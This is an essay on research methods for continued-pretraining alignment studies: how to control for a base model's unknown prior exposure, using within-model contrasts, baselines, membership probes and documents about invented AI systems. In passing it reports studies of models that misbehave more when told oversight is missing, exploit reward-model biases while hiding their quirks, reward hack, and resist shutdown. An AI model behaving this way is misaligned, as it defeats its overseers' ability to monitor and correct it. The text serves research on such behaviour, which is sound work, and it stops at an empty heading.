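# Controls for unknown prior exposure in continued-pretraining studies of AI alignment

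## What a secret training corpus can and cannot distort

In a continued-pretraining study, a researcher takes a language model that someone else built, trains it a little further on chosen documents, and measures whether its behaviour has changed. In AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, the documents usually describe how AI systems behave, such as whether they deceive their operators or let people switch them off. The experiments test whether a model comes to behave like the AI systems in its training text.

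Most continued-pretraining studies of alignment start with a model already trained on trillions of words that its developer has not published. Some of that text may bear on the behaviour under study, and nobody outside the developer knows how large this prior exposure is.

### Training stages and degrees of openness

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In pretraining, they start from random parameters and train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that a base model continues documents and will roughly imitate an assistant if the prompt is written as a dialogue. In post-training, developers use conversations, preferences and rewards to turn the base model into a proper assistant.

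Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an existing model. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) defines it by the added text, which is new or specific to some domain. Developers call it midtraining when they plan it as a stage between pretraining and post-training, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the word has no standard definition. Alignment researchers often use synthetic document finetuning, in which another model writes the training documents and all of them treat a chosen claim as true. They also tend to mix in replay data, which is ordinary text like that used in the original training, so that the model forgets less.

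Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its training corpus stays private. *Instella* (2025) puts Llama and Qwen in this group. A fully open model also comes with its training data and recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models "open-source", though many people use that label for any downloadable model. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the most thorough kind of release, which includes every training stage, intermediate checkpoint and data point, and lists Marin and Apertus as other fully open models.

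Open-weight developers disclose little about their training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens as mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". Readers can't tell from this how many stories about obedient robots it contains. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies' disclosures out of 100. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which make some of the most popular open-weight models, averaged 30, and training data was among the most opaque topics.

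Researchers keep using models with secret training data because the models are capable and familiar, and because pretraining a replacement is expensive. Some now study them alongside models whose training data are known. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers six base models and includes the OLMo and Apertus ones partly for this reason.

### Two copies of one model

Suppose a researcher downloads an open-weight base model, b, to test whether training it on stories in which AI systems accept shutdown makes it more likely to accept shutdown itself. Its pretraining data may already have included thousands of such stories, or none.

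The researcher makes two copies. One gets further training on the shutdown stories, the target documents. The other gets the same amount of training on control documents, which resemble the target documents but lack the content under test; here they might be stories about AI systems in which shutdown never comes up. The number of tokens, the learning rate and the replay data stay the same. Both copies then face the same scenarios, either through prompts laid out as dialogues or after identical post-training. Let Y_b stand for the share of scenarios in which the model lets its operator switch it off. The within-model contrast is

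effect_b = Y_b(target documents) − Y_b(control documents)

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* formalizes training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the parameters the previous phase produced. The secret corpus can therefore affect the experiment only through the weights the researcher downloaded. Both copies start from those same weights, so prior exposure cannot by itself create a difference between them. If the target documents have the same effect on the score as the control documents, the two scores match and the measured effect is zero. This is true whether the original model had seen many shutdown stories (70% minus 70%) or none (20% minus 20%).

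A little algebra shows both the strength of this argument and its limit. Write the score after training on documents D as

Y_b(D) = h_b + g_b(D)

where h_b is what the model would have scored with no added documents and g_b(D) is the change that D brings about. Subtracting one copy's score from the other's removes h_b, and with it every habit the model brought along. What remains is g_b(target documents) − g_b(control documents). The subscript b is still there. How far a given pile of stories moves a model may depend on what the model read before.

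Researchers can copy a model's weights, so the exposed and unexposed models start out identical. Epidemiologists can't do this with people. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, point out that no one can observe the same person both exposed and unexposed under the same circumstances, so epidemiologists compare groups and try to make them alike on average. Even with identical starting weights, two runs on the same documents in a different order produce slightly different models, so researchers need several runs per condition to see how much of a gap is noise. These runs all use one base model, so they don't show whether another would respond the same way.

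### What stays uncertain

Epidemiologists call it effect modification when the size of an intervention's effect depends on another variable. In the shutdown example, a model with no prior exposure might go from 20% to 45%, while one already trained on thousands of such stories goes from 80% to 85%. The effects, 25 points and 5 points, are each correct for the model in which they were measured. Prior exposure could also make the effect larger, if the older stories gave the model a concept of the compliant machine for the new ones to build on.

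Some evidence on the direction of the distortion comes from studying skills rather than dispositions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave older and newer base models the same practice material for benchmark tasks. The older models, which had probably seen less such material before, gained far more. Whether prior exposure also reduces the gain from training a disposition, such as accepting shutdown, is an open question.

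Whether an effect appears to depend on prior exposure also depends on the scale used to measure it. If one model goes from 20% to 30% and another goes from 40% to 60%, the second effect is twice as large in percentage points, but the two are equal as ratios. Igelström and colleagues note that if the intervention and the modifier both influence the outcome, effect modification must appear on at least one of these scales. A study that reports "no dependence on prior exposure" therefore has to specify the scale.

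An effect may differ between models for reasons other than prior exposure. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* illustrates the problem with the effects of childhood and adult nutrition on diabetes. We can ask whether better adult nutrition helps more among people who ate well as children, or whether it would help more if someone had intervened to improve their childhood diet. Only the second question, which epidemiologists call one of interaction, is about childhood diet as a cause. Prior exposure in released models is like childhood diet in the first question, because no experimenter set it, and models trained on more shutdown stories also differ in size, architecture and the rest of their training data.

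#### Installing or reawakening

A positive contrast leaves open whether the documents created the disposition or made a pattern that pretraining had already built more likely to appear. Documents that can create the disposition would do so even in a model with no relevant earlier training, while documents that only strengthen an existing pattern would have no effect on a model that never saw the earlier text. A developer who removes AI fiction from a corpus and then adds the shutdown stories at the end can therefore count on the published effect only if the stories can create the disposition on their own.

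Marks and colleagues give a reason to take reawakening seriously. They argue that a base model learns to simulate a large cast of characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about a secret goal that it should not reveal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, the stock example in writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal, which looks like something from the pretraining text.

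*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Training on narrow bad advice can make a model misbehave broadly, and Nadaf traced this to a pattern of internal activity that was present before that training. Blocking the pattern during training cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. This favours reawakening, but the block also abolished the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to produce, so it may have hindered learning more generally. The study also used a single model that had already been through post-training, so the pattern may not come from the pretraining corpus.

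A disposition can also be partly new and partly learned in earlier training. A model that learns from new documents to accept shutdown relies on concepts it already had, such as an operator, an off switch and an AI system. At best, an experiment can establish which part of the disposition was new.

#### The dose, the test and the next model

The researcher knows how many documents the study added, but not how many on the same subject the model had already seen. Ten thousand documents might be the model's entire exposure to the subject or a small addition to a hundred thousand. If each further document changes behaviour less than the one before, a weak result could mean either that the documents are ineffective or that the model had already seen so many that more made little difference. A finding that ten thousand documents suffice is therefore about ten thousand documents added to an unknown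 number of earlier ones.

Even if the corpus were public, researchers would have to decide what counts as exposure before they could measure it. For example, it is unclear whether a synopsis of a film in which a computer fights to avoid being shut down should count, and if so, whether it should count negatively. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had the same problem with benchmarks. They could not observe prior practice, partly because developers did not disclose it and partly because it was unclear which kinds of training counted as practice.

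The model may also have been trained on the evaluation. If the shutdown scenarios have been on the web for years with the approved answers attached, both copies could score 97%, showing no difference even if the stories had changed the model's behaviour everywhere else. The target documents might also resemble the test closely enough to help one copy recall the answers more than the other. Outsiders can rarely check for this exposure. Wan and colleagues found that no company they scored adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its evaluations. Earlier training can also raise scores without including the actual questions. In the benchmark work, newer models had no clear advantage on two tests until the questions were put in multiple-choice form, which suggests that the models had been trained on that format.

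An effect in one Qwen model is weak evidence that the same effect will appear in Llama, whose developer chose different training text. It is even weaker evidence about a model trained from scratch with the stories included. In continued pretraining, the stories come last and in concentrated form, while in pretraining from scratch they are scattered among trillions of other tokens, many of which come later. Timing does seem to matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports different rates of misaligned answers when such documents were inserted at different stages.

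### When prior exposure really is a confounder

Confounding, as Igelström and colleagues define it, can arise when the exposure and the outcome share an uncontrolled common cause. In the within-model contrast, the researcher decides which copy gets which documents, and the corpus doesn't influence that decision, so the model's past doesn't confound the experiment in this sense. People often mistakenly use "confounding" for all these worries. Similar confusion is common elsewhere; *Rothman diagrams* (2023) remarks that confounding and effect modification are almost inextricably entangled in the minds of many epidemiologists.

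Compare two released models and the situation changes. Developer P has added shutdown stories to its training data, developer Q has not, and P's model accepts shutdown more often. But a developer cautious enough to add the stories may also have kept more writing about AI safety in the rest of its corpus. The developer's caution then lies behind both the added stories and the prior exposure, and the prior exposure affects behaviour on its own account. The gap between the models splits into two parts:

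Y_P(target) − Y_Q(control) = [Y_P(target) − Y_P(control)] + [Y_P(control) − Y_Q(control)]

The first bracket is the effect of the stories on P's model. The second is the difference that would have existed between the two models without the stories. No amount of testing on the two finished models can separate the two brackets.

The second bracket can be large. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models and found that, for equal computing power, those trained after November 2023 beat the older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. The advantage disappeared once every model had received the same ample practice on the tasks. This method suits benchmarks, where the aim is to compare models on an equal footing. It would not suit an alignment study of this kind, because giving both P's and Q's models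 shutdown stories until neither could absorb more would remove the difference the study set out to explain.

Since the remaining doubts differ in kind, so do the controls for them.

| What is uncertain | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Whether two released models differ because of the added documents or because of their pasts | The within-model contrast, run separately in each model |
| Whether the content of the documents matters, or only their subject and style | Closely matched control documents |
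| Whether prior exposure enlarges or shrinks the effect | Experiments that set prior exposure on purpose |
| Whether the documents install a disposition or reawaken one | A baseline measurement of the base model; documents about an invented concept |
| How large the total dose is | Several doses of added text; a fully open model whose corpus researchers can search |
| Whether the model has read the evaluation | A baseline measurement; newly written test scenarios; a search of a public corpus |
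| Whether the result holds for another model | Repeats across model families |
| Whether the result holds for training from scratch | Models pretrained with and without the text |

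## Measuring the base model before the intervention

A baseline tests the downloaded checkpoint before the researcher adds any documents. In the notation of the shutdown example, it measures h_b. The within-model contrast cancels h_b, so a researcher could estimate the effect without a baseline, but the estimate would be hard to interpret. If both trained copies accept shutdown 96% of the time, only a baseline can show whether the model started out that way or whether the control documents changed it as much as the target documents did.

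### The procedure

The untouched checkpoint takes the same test as the trained copies:

1. Write the items, prompts and scoring rules, and fix them before looking at any trained copy.
2. Run the untouched checkpoint on every item, with the sampling settings that the trained copies will get.
3. If the trained copies will go through post-training before the test, put another copy of the checkpoint through the same post-training with no added documents, and test that one too.
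4. Count refusals and unusable answers separately.
5. Include some questions in the same format that any competent model should get right.
6. Shuffle the answers from all the copies together before scoring, so that the judge can't tell which copy wrote what.

Step 3 separates the disposition from skill at answering questions. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 26 open questions about situations that affect animals and had another model grade the answers for compassion. The base model scored 10.2%. Generic instruction training alone raised the score to 17–20%. A researcher who compared the raw base model with a copy that had received both documents and instruction training would wrongly credit the documents with those 7 to 10 points.

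Refusals can also distort the comparison between the original and trained models. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents asserting false claims, some of them about events after the model's original training data ended. On open questions about those events, the original model declined to answer 50% of the time and the trained model 20%. The reported belief rates cover only the questions each model answered, so the two rates describe different sets of questions.

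Step 5 includes easy questions because training can damage a model in ways that look like a change of values. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing good traits that Gemini supposedly has. When the team started from a post-trained checkpoint, it struggled to distinguish a model that refused to make a tool call from one that had forgotten how. Standard capability benchmarks may miss this kind of damage. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) found that synthetic document finetuning made models' written reasoning shrink or disappear on alignment tests, while their scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The easy questions should therefore resemble the alignment items.

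### Getting a usable answer from a base model

A base model continues text, so the researcher has to write a prompt whose natural continuation is an answer. Tice and colleagues set out a scenario and two possible actions, labelled A and B, and ended the prompt with the word "Answer" and an opening bracket. They counted whichever letter the model gave the higher probability as its choice. They asked each question in four wordings, each with the options in both orders, and reported the mean and standard error over the eight versions.

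Reversing the options helps avoid mistaking a habit of picking the first one for a disposition, but averaging over the two orders can hide that habit. A model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%, which is also the expected score for a model that picks at random. The baseline should therefore include how often the model chose the first option (between 40% and 60% of the time for most of Tice and colleagues' prompts) and how often it chose the same action when the order changed. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that accuracy and sensitivity to option order can diverge, so a good average score doesn't guarantee stability.

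A score near chance may also mean that the model didn't understand the question. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from a model's training data, its answers to personality questions moved closer to chance. They attributed this to the model's poor understanding of how an "AI system" should behave, which is different from having a moderate personality.

Some base models have little practice with multiple choice, so Tice and colleagues put a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into the midtraining of every model they built. Someone working with a downloaded checkpoint can instead begin each prompt with two or three solved questions on a neutral subject, using the same ones for every copy. They can also use the cloze format, which compares the probabilities of the answers' full text and ignores the letters. According to *Models Know Models Best* (2026), the same model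 can perform very differently on the same questions in the two formats, and the letter format doesn't always give better results, even in models that are good at matching letters to options. Both formats are therefore worth running on the untouched checkpoint.

Researchers sometimes search for a single good prompt. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes trying 32 combinations of instruction, answer format and option symbol on a base model and keeping the one with the most balanced predictions. This is risky in a before-and-after comparison, because a prompt that gives balanced predictions before training may not do so afterward. Averaging over a fixed set of prompts avoids the problem.

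The character named in the prompt can greatly affect the baseline. Tice and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama-2 7B, which chose the misaligned action 44% of the time when the prompt contained only instructions for answering. The rate fell to 30% when the prompt added that the model was an AI assistant, and to 19% when it called the assistant helpful, honest and harmless. The same changes moved OLMo-3 7B only from 15% to 13%. The gap between the two models was thus 29 points under the first prompt and about 6 under the last, so a baseline measured under one persona is weak evidence of how a model behaves under others.

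### Knowledge, attitude and behaviour

A model can learn a claim from documents without endorsing it, and can endorse it without acting on it. The baseline and the final test should therefore measure all three separately. For the shutdown stories, the items might look like this:

| Measure | Example item |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the claim | How do AI systems usually respond when an operator shuts them down? |
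| Stated attitude | Should an AI system let its operator shut it down? |
| Behaviour | While the model is working through a task with tools, a message announces its shutdown. Does it interfere? |

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a model's knowledge and stated preferences can be a poor guide to its behaviour. They trained models on documents about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading runs, then fine-tuned them on examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two conflicted at test time, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of cases. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. Yet both versions had about the same knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to claim that they preferred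 following rules to making a profit, so interviewing the models would not have revealed the difference.

In the Gemini 3 Flash work, Google DeepMind found that recall improved before behaviour did. The team tested recall with abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" and had another model score each point in the answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the traits in the training documents. To test behaviour, it used tasks with tools and conversations of several turns, because some failures, such as changing one's mind whenever the user pushes back, can't occur in a single exchange. In one test, another model tried for five turns to provoke a violation of a given trait. The first document-trained models did better on recall but did not reliably show the traits in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the behaviour tests.

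The team called its recall test a knowledge evaluation, but a question about important values can also lead the model to state an attitude. The base model would probably mention honesty or kindness too, so the score means little without a baseline.

Haroen and colleagues had a cleaner measure of knowledge because they invented the facts. Their models typically scored 0% on open questions about those facts before training and over 80% after it. They avoided multiple choice because the right option is often easy to guess, so even an untrained model could have scored above chance. With a baseline of zero, nearly all of the later score must come from the training. But inventing the facts doesn't guarantee a zero baseline. In one of their experiments, the model scored 33% before training. We also can't infer anything about related dispositions from a zero on the facts, because a model that has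 never read about a fictional company may still have read a lot about machines that misbehave when nobody is watching.

Base models often endorse real or realistic claims at rates well above zero. Slocum and colleagues found that, before training, their model often endorsed their false claims about recent events. They had chosen surprising true events, so the false versions, in which the events never happened, sounded more likely. Their work also shows that one kind of knowledge question isn't enough. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

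Researchers must also decide whether attitude questions should allow a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a forced choice between two values can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one or from none. When the abstract questions allowed a neutral answer, models' stated preferences agreed much better with their choices in concrete scenarios. When the scenarios allowed one, many models kept choosing it, and the correlation dropped to around zero or below. There may be no right policy, but researchers have to use the same one before and after training.

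### Floors, ceilings and changes

If the base model accepts shutdown in 97 of 100 scenarios, training on even perfect documents can add only 3 points. The sampling error on that score is about 1.7 points, so the experiment could hardly detect the improvement. This is a ceiling effect, and a floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Researchers can avoid both by measuring the baseline in advance, then writing harder items for a model near the ceiling or selecting items on which the base model's answers vary. Haroen and colleagues selected some of their scenarios by the model's behaviour before any training. After selecting items this way, researchers should measure the baseline again with fresh samples, because some items will have passed by chance.

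Floors also distort comparisons between models with different baseline scores. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the midtraining of two models. In the model trained on ordinary web text, the documents cut the rate of misaligned choices from 44.7% to 6.0%. In the other, whose training data contained little about AI, they cut it from 30.9% to 2.3%. Which model the documents affected more depends on the measure. The rate fell by 38.7 points in the first model and 28.6 in the second, which suggests that earlier exposure to text about AI made the documents more effective, but the second model's rate could have fallen by at most 30.9 points. The odds (misaligned choices per aligned choice) fell by a factor of about 13 in the first model and about 19 in the second, which suggests that earlier exposure made the documents less effective.

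It is tempting to avoid such problems by comparing changes instead of final scores. For two copies of one checkpoint this makes no difference, because the shared baseline cancels. Changes become useful when the starting points differ. Suppose a researcher could afford to train model P only on the target documents and model Q only on the control documents. The difference-in-differences estimate is

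[Y_P(target) − h_P] − [Y_Q(control) − h_Q]

If P went from 60% to 80% and Q from 20% to 25%, the final scores differ by 55 points, while the difference-in-differences is 20 − 5 = 15. Those 15 points are the effect of the target content on P only if the control documents would also have raised P by 5 points. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, which *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) defines as the requirement that, without the treatment, the average outcome in both groups would have changed in parallel.

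Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale. Q's score rose by 5 points, or a quarter of its starting value. If the control documents would also have raised P's score by a quarter, P would have reached 75%, leaving an effect of 5 points instead of 15. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that the assumption holds on every such scale only under a much stronger condition, which concerns the whole distribution of untreated outcomes and not just the average. Random assignment is the best-known way to satisfy this condition. There is no assurance that two released models with different histories satisfy it, so running both sets of documents in P is a much better design.

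Difference-in-differences is more convincing within one model, where it can remove side effects of training that are unrelated to the claim. Haroen and colleagues instructed Kimi K2.6 to pursue a hidden goal only when unobserved, then trained it on documents that made a notice about missing oversight more believable. Misbehaviour rose from 11% to 90% in prompts with the notice and from 3% to 14% in prompts without it. Subtracting the 11-point rise from the 79-point rise leaves 68 points for the documents' specific effect. This assumes that any general drift would have been equally large in both kinds of prompt.

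### Why a low score does not prove absence

Suppose the base model accepts shutdown in only 5% of scenarios. Its training data may have contained few stories about compliant machines, or it may have contained thousands, and even more about machines that resist. Or the stories may have left the model with a disposition that this prompt doesn't bring out.

A model can also retain facts that it fails to give when asked open questions. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that one model's score on open trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after fine-tuning. Its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts hardly changed, and it still ranked the first token of the correct answer near the top. The open questions alone would have suggested that the model had lost the knowledge. Dispositions may be even harder to elicit, and may need a leading prompt like the one that elicited the paperclip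 goal from Claude Opus 4. Haroen and colleagues therefore treat what they elicit as a lower bound, and do not take a null result as evidence that a model lacks the propensity.

A researcher can make a low baseline more informative by varying the character and the kind of text in the prompts. If the model accepts shutdown 5% of the time as an AI assistant but 60% of the time as the robot in a children's story, training on the target documents may be transferring an existing pattern from one character to another. If the rate is low in every prompt tested, a new disposition is more likely, though untested prompts might still reveal an existing one. A high baseline doesn't prove that the model was exposed to shutdown stories, since it could have generalized from text about obedient employees.

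### Probing for prior exposure

The simplest probe for traces of the text itself is phrase completion. The researcher takes a distinctive sentence from a suspected source, gives the model the first half, and checks whether it produces the second half word for word. Researchers have done this with stock phrases from Chinese state media. The endings must be hard to predict, and the researcher should also test invented sentences in the same style to measure how often the model produces the right ending without having been trained on it. A match is good evidence that the model was trained on the phrase, but it doesn't show which source the phrase came from. A model that can finish "I'm sorry, Dave" may have been trained on the screenplay of *2001: A Space Odyssey* or only on some of the many jokes that quote it. A miss is only weak evidence against exposure, because a model can be trained on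 a text without memorising it.

Likelihood-based membership tests don't require the model to reproduce anything. The researcher runs a document d through the model and computes L(d), the average log-probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. Training on a document tends to raise this number. The trouble is that simple, formulaic text gets a high L whether or not the model has read it. Some tests correct for this using only the model in question, for instance by comparing L with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the document, or by looking only at the tokens the model found least likely. A stronger correction subtracts the score from a reference model that never trained on the document:

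L_model(d) − L_reference(d)

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, go one step further. They inserted one document from each of many matched pairs into a model's training, choosing by coin flip, and held out the other. They then computed

[L_model(inserted) − L_reference(inserted)] − [L_model(held out) − L_reference(held out)]

This is another difference-in-differences. The second bracket removes any gain that similar documents share, such as the gain from training on other papers in the same field. Without matched pairs, the results can easily mislead. For example, if the suspected documents are older than the comparison documents, a test may be detecting their age rather than prior exposure.

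When a model's training corpus is secret, nobody outside the developer has a comparison document known to be absent from it, or a reference model that is identical except for the document being tested. Even with a near-perfect reference on OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues could rarely identify a single document that the model had been trained on once. A positive result would also concern only that document. An alignment researcher wants to know about all the text on shutdown that the model was trained on, including paraphrases, arguments and film reviews, and no membership test measures that total.

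The remaining probe tests for knowledge of the evaluation itself. A base model may not answer a direct question, so the researcher writes the opening of an article about the test, or the first half of one of its scenarios, and lets the model continue. If the model reproduces the rest of a scenario exactly, the test was probably in its training data. Naming the authors or describing the aim could come from training on a paper about the test. Recognising that a scenario is a test is weaker evidence still. Kimi K2.6 recognised one of Haroen and colleagues' own scenarios as an evaluation in every run, helped by a prompt that mentioned evaluations. Even if all these probes are negative, the training data may have included paraphrases of the questions. The researcher can also write new scenarios of similar difficulty and compare the untouched model's scores on the old and new sets. A large gap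 suggests that the old scenarios are familiar, provided the two sets are equally hard.

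## Writing documents about invented concepts

No probe can measure how much a model has already read about machines and off switches. A researcher can avoid this problem by making up a concept, such as an AI system with an invented name, and training the model on documents about it. Nobody has written about this system before, so the added documents are the model's only exposure to it, and the researcher knows the total amount. If the trained model can describe what the system does, it either learned that during the experiment or guessed.

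### Early experiments with invented chatbots and facts

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. The Pangolin chatbot answers in German, for example, and the Aardvark chatbot responds to a country's name with that country's international calling code. The training text described these habits but gave no examples of them. At test time, the researchers named a chatbot in the prompt and asked it a question without mentioning its habit, then counted how often the model answered as that chatbot would.

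After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Training on 300 paraphrases instead raised the score to 17%. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder. The best model scored 9% on a more difficult version, in which the prompt gave only an alias, such as the name of the chatbot's maker, so the model had to combine facts from two documents.

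The study also compared two copies of LLaMA-7B, one trained on all the descriptions and the other on all except those of Pangolin. Both copies then underwent reinforcement learning, with a small reward for positive film reviews and a much larger one for any reply in German. After 500 steps, the first copy replied in German 88% of the time, while the second never discovered the larger reward. Both copies could already write German, so the Pangolin documents accounted for the difference.

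In later experiments more closely related to alignment, researchers at Anthropic trained models on documents about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score. This training changed how often the models reward hacked, mostly within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. However, reward hacking was already a familiar subject, so the models may have learned the behaviour beforehand.

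In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wrote documents about made-up biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. They then trained a model to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about. Slocum and colleagues explain that the training also taught the model not to talk about its quirks, so that auditing teams could practise uncovering them. The model can't have learned about the made-up biases in pretraining, but it may already have tended to please whoever grades it.

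The classic design for facts comes from *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 passages about made-up entities, such as a fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the continuing pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each passage appeared once, ten times word for word, or ten times in different wordings. The researchers tracked the probability the models assigned to the right endings of 1,800 incomplete sentences. Each exposure raised the probability, but the gain faded as training continued on other text. Exact repetition produced larger gains than paraphrase, but those gains faded faster, and the two ended at a similar level.

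Chang and colleagues ran the experiment on checkpoints from three stages of pretraining. The last checkpoint had trained on about nine times as much text as the first, but the later checkpoints gained no more from each exposure than the earlier ones. None had trained on text about the invented entities, so this suggests that the amount of earlier text matters little when a model learns a new fact. Alignment researchers worry about earlier text on the same subject, which this experiment did not vary.

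### Inventing the concept

A researcher who wants to know whether documents can teach a model how a particular AI system responds to shutdown first needs a name for that system. "SafeHelper" would suggest the answer, and even a neutral English word has associations. A coined word such as Orvantil has fewer, though the model will split it into tokens that occur in other words. The researcher can coin several names and randomly assign them to behaviours. They can also train one copy of the model on documents in which Orvantil accepts shutdown and Quessimar resists it, and another copy on the same documents with the names swapped.

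A short program that joins random syllables is a better source of names than a language model, which tends to reuse the same ones. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to build a dataset in which one multiple-choice question has Dr. Lila Harrington, Lillian Abbott and Lila Sorvino as three of its four answers. Web text now includes a lot of writing by language models, so a corpus may already contain the names they often generate.

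The researcher next writes a description detailed enough to keep the documents consistent. Slocum and colleagues write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences. Without this, the model that writes the documents has to fill in the gaps itself and may do so differently each time. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the documents might disagree about the length of a year on Earth. The description of Orvantil should cover who built it, what work it does, what happens when an operator switches it off, and why its designers wanted that. The researcher can write the test questions from the same description.

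Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-4o to build their descriptions in two stages. The model first wrote a short premise around an assigned year and a few random words, which helped vary the premises. It then expanded each premise into a fact sheet of people, events, places, times and reasons. The researchers instructed it to avoid science-fiction tropes such as time travel so that the text could pass for an ordinary web page.

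The writing model then turns the description into documents. For each of 100 invented events, Kirchenbauer and colleagues produced 15 documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents for each claim, each about 500 tokens long. Their writing model listed document types, generated ideas for each type, wrote drafts, and then criticised and revised them. The documents for one claim cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5 or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

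Slocum and colleagues also found that documents worked much better when they were consistent with the description and stated the claim directly. A realistic appearance helped much less. Generating the same number of documents from a wider range of prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much better at applying the claim in loosely related tasks. Variety should therefore matter especially in a study of dispositions, which have to appear in situations that the documents never mention. Kirchenbauer and colleagues similarly found that models trained on the bare fact sheets memorised them almost perfectly, yet improved less on questions than models trained on the varied documents.

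Before training, the researcher should read a sample of the documents to check for two problems. First, some may demonstrate the behaviour instead of describing it, which matters if the experiment is about learning from descriptions. Berglund and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand for this reason. Second, the writing model may repeatedly describe the invented facts as surprising. Slocum and colleagues found that words of surprise were much more common in their documents than in web text, and that asking the trained model about its surprising beliefs often led it to reveal the implanted claim. They recommend ensuring that the writing model does not present the claims as unexpected.

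### Checking that the concept is absent

Dates provide the best evidence that a model has not seen an invented concept. If the developer published the checkpoint before the researcher coined the name "Orvantil", the model can't have trained on documents about Orvantil, even if its corpus is secret. It could have seen the word only if someone else had already used it independently. Chang and colleagues reasoned this way when they assumed that OLMo had never encountered passages that GPT-4 had just made up.

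The researcher can check for accidental matches by searching the web and large public corpora for the name, its likely misspellings and a few distinctive phrases from the description. A match is a reason to choose another name. If the name is a random string of syllables, finding no match suggests that it is new to the model, though an undisclosed pretraining corpus may include private or licensed text that outsiders cannot search.

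A fact can be absent from the corpus and still be easy to guess. One of Chang and colleagues' test sentences mentions a historic agreement with one of Mars's moons, and the model has to supply the name Deimos. Mars has only two moons, so a model that has never read the passage has a good chance of being right. Researchers should therefore test every question on the model before continued pretraining and discard those it can answer.

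Kirchenbauer and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o attempt each question once with the source document and once without it. They dropped exact duplicates and the questions it could answer without the document, which left 3,036 of the original 7,500. They then converted these to multiple choice, which made some of them easy to guess. For example, one question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and only one of the four options is a person's name. Before any training on the invented documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered about 31% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The final check should therefore use the model under study and the exact format of the test.

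What happened after training is more troubling. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained this model on documents about two-thirds of the events and tested it on all of them:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The two gains differ by half a percentage point. This difference estimates the effect of knowing the particular events, and with about 3,000 questions it is too small to distinguish from noise. A smaller Llama model trained only on ordinary web text did not improve, so the invented documents seem to have caused the gains. But most of what the model learned was probably about the general character of the documents and their likely answers. For example, "Western and Eastern" was a wrong option in many questions, and in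 both groups more than a quarter of the newly correct answers came from questions where the model had originally chosen it.

An invented concept thus needs other invented concepts for comparison. The researcher can write descriptions and questions for a second set of invented systems, leave these out of training, and test the model on them too. If the model becomes just as likely to answer that these systems accept shutdown as that Orvantil does, the training has taught it something about invented AI systems in general, or about the expected answer, and nothing specific to Orvantil.

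### A new name for an old behaviour

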